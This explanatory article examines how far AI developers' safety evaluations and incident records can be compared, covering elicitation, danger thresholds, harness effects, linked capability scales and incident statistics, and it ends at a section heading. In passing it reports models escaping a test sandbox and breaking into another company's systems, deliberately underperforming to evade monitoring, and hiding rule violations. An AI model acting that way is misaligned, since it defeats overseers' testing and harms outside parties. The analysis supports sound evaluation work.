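# Comparing safety evaluations and incident records across AI developers that use different methods

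## How AI developers test for danger and record failures

Developers of advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They also record incidents in which a model caused damage or accessed something without permission. Each developer uses its own tests, sets its own danger levels and decides which incidents to record. Governments, outside researchers and the developers themselves want to know how far they can compare test results across companies or combine their incident records.

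Two releases in September 2026 show the difficulty of comparing safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The safety report published with it, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks that use them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model equals or beats two of the company's strong earlier models on every cyber test in the report, and that the company saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities".

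OpenAI judged Astra against its own policy, while Anthropic judged Opus against its own internal tests and earlier models. The milder verdict on Opus may mean that it is weaker and less dangerous than Astra. It could also result from a harder test, less effort to get the best out of the model, or a stricter idea of what counts as "novel". The two statements don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

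### From a threat to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an ability dangerous only if it weakens some constraint on a believable path to harm. It compares that path to climbing over a gate with a ladder. Each actor arrives with part of the ladder, built from money, skill, staff or materials, and AI supplies some of the missing rungs. A good explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person with no centrifuges but may do more for a state that already has nuclear engineers. A model's danger therefore depends on who uses it, so two developers who worry about different actors will write different tests.

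An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm and by what steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an inexperienced attacker. The test prompts should then be as clumsy as that person's would be, and testers might take them from recordings of real novices. The threat model also guides the choice of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A relative assessment checks whether a new model scores below an older one that the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on one skill that experts think limits attackers, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices work through a harmless stand-in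 for a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Test items for cyberattacks are often "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Test items for biology may be open questions or predictions about experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, which uses 21 unpublished laboratory results from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but it is also hard for another developer to repeat the test.

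The score depends heavily on the next step, elicitation, which is everything testers do to get a model's best performance. They rewrite prompts, allow more attempts, train the model further on the subject, switch off its safeguards, or build a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and turns during a test). They try to match what a determined attacker would manage. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to have done so. Elicitation can also push a score too high if testers tune the model on the same tasks they later use to measure it, so the institute keeps tuning tasks separate from test tasks.

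A person, a program or another AI model scores the answers. A program can check whether the model found the flag. Open answers need a marking scheme written by experts, and at the institute an AI model applies the scheme after staff have calibrated it against human markers. A score means little without a baseline, usually the performance of human experts or earlier models. Evaluators must then decide what level of performance would really lower the barriers to harm, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the hardest parts of the process.

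OpenAI went through these steps for GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test using flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. An attempt succeeded if the model got the target computer to run instructions of the attacker's choosing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, an outside security firm, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target or solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI rated both new models "Critical" and released them with tighter default limits on risky requests, accepting that these would hinder some legitimate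 security research.

GPT-6 Astra had received the same "Critical" rating, although its success rate on that browser test was 22 points lower. The rating is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so readers cannot infer a test score from it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. OpenAI, for example, simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was also significantly more capable at cyber tasks. These results are compatible because, as CSIS points out, a disobedient model can be harmless, while a malicious user can make an obedient one dangerous.

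In a capability test, the model should try as hard as it can, while in a propensity test it should behave as it normally would. A model that recognises a test can spoil the first kind by holding back and the second by behaving well. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. When some biology scores for GPT-6.2 fell slightly, the commentator thezvi raised the worry in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model might be doing something similar unprompted. This is only a suspicion, and the lower scores alone cannot confirm it or rule it out.

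### Cards, thresholds and incident records

Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. A card's key finding is whether the model has reached a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds and uses separate sets of biology tests for the two, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic divides chemical and biological ability into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones, and it put Opus 5.5 at CB-1. OpenAI's "High" does not necessarily match Anthropic's CB-1, because the two companies set their thresholds separately and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

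Cards mostly cover what happened in tests. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a boundary people had set for it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Definitions of both vary, and near misses are especially hard to classify because someone has to decide what would otherwise have happened.

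Anthropic's reports on misuse show how a developer's rules for blocking requests affect what it records. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, a scientist used Claude in May 2026 to prepare a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic saw signs that the work was for a military research body. It could not always tell weapons work from vaccine research in biology, and it chose to block such activity without waiting to be certain. A developer with a more permissive rule might have allowed the same request and recorded nothing. Anthropic has also widened its restrictions as its models have improved, so a rise in blocked requests could reflect the wider restrictions as easily as a growing threat.

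Outside evaluators also test models, often before release, and their findings sometimes lead the developer to change what it ships. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risk, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate screening software switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding concerned one of several layers of protection.

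Outside testers depend on the developer for access and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had agreed to five business days to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra but got four, while according to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Government institutes such as the UK's can check developers' claims with some independence and draw on national-security expertise. However, the UK institute considered the science too undeveloped for its tests to certify any system as safe. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on press coverage, so they are unlikely to include events that are not known outside the company.

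### Three reasons to compare

People want to set these records side by side for three purposes, and the purposes make different demands.

The most direct use of comparisons across developers is to learn from dangerous-capability results which of two models would help an attacker more. A government with limited staff needs this to decide which models to examine first. Developers could use it too, since a relative assessment compares a model with one already known to be acceptable, which might belong to a competitor.

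Another purpose is to pass lessons from one developer to another. After the Hugging Face break-in, any company that ran similar tests had reason to ask whether models could escape its own test environment. It could answer that without a rate or a score if it knew how the models got out and whether its own set-up had the same weakness. CSIS notes that other advanced models have since turned out to have escaped controlled cyber tests.

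The remaining purpose is to pool near misses and incidents, mainly because rare failures are easier to detect in a larger record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 agent runs (long tasks that a model carries out with tools), and that six developers each carry out 5,000 runs. Each developer should expect 0.5 failures on average. The chance that a given developer sees none is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. The chance that it sees two or more, about the minimum needed to suspect a pattern, is 9%. The six records combined cover 30,000 runs, with three expected failures. The chance of seeing none falls to 5%, and the chance of seeing at least two rises to 80%.

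A record of no failures in n independent runs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. For 5,000 runs, that is 6 in 10,000, six times the true rate in the example. Near misses can provide more data because they are usually more common than serious failures, but they are useful for this only if they have the same causes.

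This requires a count of runs as well as failures, and it assumes that the six developers have similar failure rates. Three failures in 30,000 runs could also occur if one developer had a rate of 6 failures per 10,000 runs and the other five had none. The pooled rate would then hide the one developer that needed attention.

### Where the differences come from

Two developers' results may differ because they trained their models differently, tested them differently, or reported their findings differently. Only differences in the models themselves matter for a capability comparison. OpenAI credits new safety training for GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. If OpenAI is right, another developer's tests should also show the improvement.

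Test results can fail to show whether two AI systems differ in their training or only in their safeguards. SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared one underlying model and differed only in their safeguards, yet some refused requests that others answered. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic's two products also share a single model. Fable is widely available and has safeguards that block most cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos is offered to selected organisations for that work. A tester who knew only Fable would probably record a much lower cyber score, and would be wrong to attribute it to training.

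Test results can also depend on the date of the test. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the nonprofit SecureBio, describes putting the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers over about a month. Most results stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A system card would not show this change because it describes the safeguards at launch.

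Reports also differ because each developer chooses which tests to publish and how much to explain. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what such reports include. Published figures can also change. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health test after finding that it had set the test up wrongly, so any comparison that used the earlier figures relied on incorrect results. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessors on the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", which leaves open whether the company ran others.

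## What two results must share before they can be compared

The difference between two developers' scores describes their models only if the scores estimate comparable things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a medical trial in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose researchers compare survival after three years under the standard treatment with survival after two years under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless because patients on the standard treatment had an extra year in which to die. The paper sets two conditions for comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

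Two cybersecurity scores may not be comparable simply because the testers count attempts differently. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects published cyber results from many sources. The UK AI Security Institute reports the average success rate of a single attempt at its capture-the-flag problems, while OpenAI reports "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts works. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it scores 20% on the first measure and 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%, on the second.

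The tests must also be valid. A test task stands in for a dangerous task that nobody wants to run, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test task must also fail the dangerous one. If attackers have a route that avoids the tested skill, two low scores can both be accurate and still not show which model is more dangerous.

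### The parts of a score

A simple model treats a test score as a sum:

score = ability + test effect + elicitation effect + grader effect + interaction + noise

Ability belongs to the AI model. The next three terms make up the method: how hard the questions are, how much the prompts, harness and computing budget raise the score, and how generous the marking is. The interaction is what a particular model gains or loses under a particular method, for example because a developer built its harness around its own model. Noise is the change in score when testers repeat the same test on the same model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this sum, with a separate term for every combination of system, test item and AI judge.

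Suppose, with invented numbers, that model P has an ability of 60 and model Q an ability of 50. A lenient method adds nothing and a strict one takes 15 points off every model. The lenient method gives scores of 60 and 50, and the strict one gives 45 and 35. P leads both times, because a constant effect drops out when both models face the same method:

score of P − score of Q = (ability of P − ability of Q) + (interaction of P − interaction of Q) + noise

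Now suppose the strict method's harness suits Q and raises its score by 14 points. The scores become 45 and 49, so Q leads. Leaving noise aside, the ranking reverses whenever the interactions favour the weaker model by more than the gap in ability, which is 10 points here.

Developers' own reports are harder to compare. If P's developer uses the strict method and Q's developer uses the lenient one, P scores 45 and Q scores 50. Q, the weaker model, scores higher even without any interaction between model and method, because the two scores contain different method effects and subtracting one score from the other no longer removes them. A constant method effect therefore preserves rankings only among models given the same test in the same way.

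A constant effect also matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed danger threshold. If the threshold is 40, Q crosses it under the lenient method but not under the strict one, although Q ranks behind P under both. Measurement theory therefore has separate standards for ranking and for absolute judgements. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines a reliability coefficient for each. The coefficient for absolute judgements counts every source of variation as error, including those that shift all results equally.

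To measure an interaction, testers need to test several models with several methods each and run each combination more than once. With only one run per combination, they can't separate the interaction from noise, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three. The paper also gives the smallest detectable difference between two systems that share items and judges as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). If the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, two scores must differ by about 8.3 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. Adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from a judge that consistently favours one model. Reducing that error requires more judges.

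Scores can depend heavily on the AI judge and the harness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on one conversation test, at its default settings, to differences in how generously AI judges mark. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a model that exploited 5% of a set of software flaws under one harness and 71% under another. They conclude that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Lower bounds alone aren't enough to rank two models, because a model that can solve at least 50% of a set of tasks may still be more able than one that can solve at least 60%.

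### How shared models link different tests

Two developers who use different tests can still place their results on one scale, provided that something connects the tests. The standard tool is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives the chance of success as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

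When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly the chance changes around that point. The Rasch model, the simplest version, fixes a at 1. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a many-facet extension that adds terms for other influences on the score, such as the grader's strictness.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why raw percentages mislead even without any error. It rates the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI as almost equally difficult, at about 145 on Epoch's scale, but gives them slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ability of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%, so the order reverses. Two developers using different tests could therefore report 39% and 25% for equally capable models.

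This invented example of linking uses a slope of 1 throughout. Model R takes both tests and scores 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. By the formula, its ability equals the difficulty of test 1 and is one unit below the difficulty of test 2, so test 2 is one unit harder. Model P takes only test 1 and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above R. Model Q takes only test 2 and scores 62%, which puts it half a unit above the difficulty of test 2 and so one and a half units above R. Q is therefore more able than P despite its lower score, a comparison that is possible only because R took both tests.

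Remove R, and the comparison becomes impossible. Suppose that developer A's models take only test 1 and developer B's models take only test 2. The predicted scores of A's models depend only on their abilities minus the difficulty of test 1. Add any constant c to the abilities of all A's models and the same c to the difficulty of test 1:

(ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty

Every predicted score for A's models stays the same, and so does every score for B's models, because B's scores involve neither of the altered quantities. But the gap between A's models and B's models has changed by c. Since c can be any number, the data fit equally well with A far ahead, B far ahead, or the two tied.

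More runs of the same two tests would not help, because the argument holds for any amount of data. Having one of B's models take test 1 would help. If the difficulty of test 1 then rises by c, that model's ability must also rise by c to match its score. Its result on test 2 then requires the difficulty of test 2 to rise by c, and so must the abilities of the rest of B's models. Since all the abilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, the gap between A's and B's models does not change. Shared test items have the same effect as shared models.

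Another way to close the gap is to make an assumption. Someone who concludes that a model scoring 50% on one company's test is stronger than a model scoring 45% on another's has in effect assumed that the two tests are equally hard. That may be true, but the scores provide no evidence for it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the best-known linked scale for AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues began with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, and had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, about a fifth. They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so every remaining model linked at least four. They then fitted the logistic formula to all the scores at once, treating a model's average score on a whole benchmark as its chance of success.

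The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch keeps updating, and Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The unit is arbitrary too. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an index of 160 means only that a model is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between those two models.

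Conventions like this remove one free constant, but two unlinked groups of models have two, so the gap between the groups would remain undetermined. Ho and colleagues' fitting procedure would still return a definite gap, because it includes a small penalty that pulls all the values towards zero. The penalty would produce that gap without any evidence from the test results. Epoch's current procedure is safer in this respect because it starts from wide, flat assumptions about ability and reports a range of plausible values, which should be enormous if the links were missing.

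A shared test can also be too weak a link if both models score near 100% on it, because models with very different abilities could get that score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, anchored it only on the ten benchmarks that connected its older and newer models and could still separate the recent ones. Epoch found the same weakness in early comparisons of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Many of the cyber tests that people first used were nearly saturated, so they could hardly have shown a difference, and some of the results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

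A deeper objection is that one number cannot describe a model. Ho and colleagues accept this and show where their formula fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is another interaction term, between models and tests. It matters more for safety than for tracking general progress because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a highly specialised model can get a low index while being very capable in its own domain, so a model with an unremarkable general index could be unusually good at breaking into computers.

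Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch built a separate index for cyber ability by adding 34 of them and refitting the whole set, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains. An earlier version with about fifteen tests put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in June 2026 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These estimates place different developers' models on one scale for a dangerous ability, which is close to what a government would want when deciding whom to examine first. However, the intervals overlap, and the index can't show whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability, because Epoch stretches each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

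The index also depends on who supplies the scores. Some come from developers' own reports, and Epoch concedes that developers may choose favorable ones. To counter this, Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards that publish results whether or not they are favorable.

### Why private safety tests lack links

Dangerous-capability tests are badly suited to linking because many are used by only one company. OpenAI has 15 internal cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, and Epoch could find scores for them only in OpenAI's system cards. Such tests can rank OpenAI's models against each other, but they don't directly measure the gap to a competitor whose models have never been run on them.

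Anthropic ran into this problem when it built its own version of Epoch's index for the Mythos Preview system card in April 2026. The fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few tests and models appeared in both the public and internal data. Anthropic called this connection "sparse" and warned that its figures were not directly comparable with Epoch's. The internal benchmarks helped Anthropic track its own progress but did little to show how its models compared with other developers' models.

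Tests with the same name can also differ in content. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 problems in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, and OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, another public set. OpenAI also rebuilt its own capture-the-flag set between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch keeps the results from before and after the change apart. If Epoch had combined them, any change in the test's difficulty would have looked like a change in the newer models' ability.

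Yet a private test can also link results from different developers. Irregular, the outside security firm that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, owns a set of long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all reported scores on it, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the numbers are comparable. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0%. The two zeros show that both models fall well short of the test's difficulty, but not which one is closer to it. Ranking those two models would require an easier test that both had taken.

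Developers could create more links by running a competitor's model through their private tests, without showing anyone the questions. But if the competitor offers only a version with safeguards, as with Anthropic's Fable, the tester would measure the safeguards along with the model's ability.

### What an incident count contains

Incident records have a similar structure, except that the parts multiply instead of adding:

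expected reports = exposure × true rate × share detected × share reported

Exposure is the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. The formula assumes that both developers count the same things as incidents and that every report describes one real event, but in practice definitions vary and monitoring systems raise false alarms.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have the same exposure. B's models cause incidents three times as often as A's, but B's monitoring catches far fewer of them.

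| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True rate | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Events | 100 | 300 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Events detected | 80 | 60 |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 40 | 30 |

B is three times as dangerous but publishes fewer reports, so ranking the two companies by their records would reward B for its poor monitoring. The totals also vary by chance. If each company's expected total were 35 reports, the difference between their actual totals would have a standard deviation of about 8, so a gap of 10 would not be unusual even if every other factor were equal.

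The count also has the same limit as unlinked tests. Multiplying B's true rate by any factor k and dividing its detected share by k leaves the expected number of reports unchanged, so more reports will never separate the two. Detection has to be measured independently, for instance by staging a known number of violations and counting how many the monitoring catches. If B caught 20 of 100 staged violations, and these were as easy to spot as real ones, a reader who also knew B's exposure and its reported share could calculate the true rate: 30 / (1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 3 in 10,000.

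Comparing one developer's reports over time has the same problem. If B improved its monitoring from 20% to 60%, its expected reports would rise from 30 to 90 even if its models behaved exactly as before.

Something like this may have happened with software flaws in 2026. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. The model may have been much better at finding flaws, or people may have been searching much harder, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits. Epoch thought earlier models might have been able to find the same flaws. In the curl project's code, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

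Developers need to report exposure as a number and in the same unit. Anthropic wrote that during internal testing, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had broken a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions (under 0.001%). Another developer might count whole agent runs. If a run contained 200 interactions (an invented figure), a rate just under Anthropic's ceiling could mean that this behavior occurred in as many as 1 in 500 runs. Anthropic's percentage also covers only the cases it noticed.

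### What a record without incidents shows

The bound of about 3/n in the earlier example of 5,000 runs is called the rule of three. The 3 appears because the chance of n clean runs is close to e^(−np) when the true rate p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. A million clean runs put the rate below roughly 3 in a million.

This bound assumes that every incident would have led to a report. If only a share s of incidents does, the runs bound p × s rather than p, and the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(n × s). Developer B detects 20% of its incidents and reports half of those, so s is 0.1. A million runs without a report would show only that its true rate is below 30 in a million.

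When several developers have each recorded no incidents, pooling their records bounds their average incident rate but doesn't tighten the bound on any one developer's rate. Let developer i have n_i runs and a true incident rate of p_i. The chance that no developer sees an incident is close to e^(−(n_1p_1 + n_2p_2 + ...)), so the 95% bound on the sum is n_1p_1 + n_2p_2 + ... ≤ 3. Dividing by the total number of runs, N, gives an upper bound of 3/N on the average rate, with each developer weighted by its runs. The individual bounds don't tighten because, as in the earlier example of six developers, one developer could account for the whole sum.

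Suppose a large developer contributes 970,000 clean runs and a small one contributes 30,000. Their pooled rate is below 3 in a million. The small developer's rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or 100 in a million, which is 33 times the pooled rate. Its runs make up only 3% of the total, so even a high rate would hardly change the pooled one. A regulator who applied the pooled rate to the small developer would be relying almost entirely on the large developer's record.

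If the two rates are equal, the pooled bound applies to each developer. But their equality is a claim about causes, and a record with no incidents does little to test it. Statisticians often compromise by giving each group its own rate and estimating from the data how widely the rates differ, as Epoch does with the slopes of its benchmarks. When every developer reports zero incidents, however, the data contain very little information about how much the rates differ, so the result depends mostly on the analyst's initial assumptions. Pooling then has to be justified by other evidence, such as evidence that the companies use similar harnesses and monitoring.

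Similar harnesses also weaken the calculation by making failures less independent. A thousand copies of one agent, running the same task behind the same faulty barrier, may all stay inside or all get out. They add a thousand runs to n but may provide little more evidence about the barrier than a single run would.

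## How much a score changes when only the method changes

Testers can measure how a change in method affects a score by testing the same model before and after the change. If they do this with several models, they also learn whether the change shifts every score equally or affects some models differently. In most published cases, something else changed along with the method.

### The answer format

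In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two sets of results for the same two OpenAI models. OpenAI had each model pick one answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later had them pick every correct answer on the list, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

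The second format is harder partly because guessing is less likely to succeed. On a question with five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of picking a single right answer but only about a 3% chance of picking the right set from the 31 possible ones. The two models tied in the easier format, but o3's score fell 15 points in the harder one and o1's fell 24, which put o3 nine points ahead. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the limit of what the easier format could measure.

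Some of the nine points may have causes other than the change in format. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions. A different organisation ran the second test and may have prompted the models differently.

The format also affects comparisons with people. The human experts' scores on this test come from the harder format, so comparing them with a model's single-answer score overstates how well the model did.

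### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. It doesn't test a dangerous ability, but it shows unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a score. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It also lists results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

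| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large when both runs use maximum effort (36 points). Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter. The effect of one part of the method can therefore depend on another, and a developer that reported only the effort level would omit most of what determined the score.

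OpenAI had already looked into the cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

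Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates the progress from Sol to Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

A suitable harness might also erase the lead of one developer's model over another's. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in it, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor's claim is unverified and may involve a different set of games. Astra leads Opus 5 by 32 points when both use the Standard harness. If the claim holds up, that lead disappears when each model uses a harness that suits it, because both would score at the top of the scale, where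 the test can no longer separate them.

Programming tests show similarly large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both scores fell by 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead. The difference for o4-mini was nearly 48 points, so the harness did not affect every model equally.

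On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the choice of harness seems to matter about as much as the choice of model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that a typical model's scores ranged over 15.6 points across harnesses, while a typical harness's scores ranged over 12.0 points across models. Different teams made these submissions, so some of the apparent effect of the harness may come from the team's skill. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness also typically differed by 5.4 points.

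That paper fits the leaderboard scores with one fixed effect per harness and one per model, and the fit explains 98.9% of the variation. This is only weak evidence that harnesses shift all models' scores by the same amount. The fit has 16 adjustable values for only 20 results, from 10 harnesses and 7 models, so it would almost certainly have matched them closely even if some harnesses helped certain models more than others.

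*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) suggests that the effect is smaller. Across many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The two results may be compatible, because a harness that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another has little effect on average. The Harbor analysis assumes that each harness has the same effect on every model, so it can't show whether changing the harness changes how the models rank.

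*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tests whether model rankings depend on the harness by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. It scores how closely the resulting rankings agree. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where changing the harness could change which model looked best. The estimates are rough, and the range for the lower one runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Still, they suggest that a ranking from one harness may hold in another on some tests but not on others, and that testers can't tell which without trying a second harness.

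Some apparent changes in ranking are probably due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks in a hard set, and so did rerunning the same harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score varied by as much as 0.267 across four harnesses. With 15 tasks per harness, that is a difference of four tasks, and the noise in a single trial is about two tasks, according to the paper.

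*What Does a Harness Buy?* finds that the same harness can help one model and hurt another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) estimates that Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher than predicted in the Goose harness, but this fell to 1.9 points when the analysis left out a third model, Qwen3.8. An estimate of how well a harness suits a model therefore depends on which other models the testers include.

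### Time horizons and cheating

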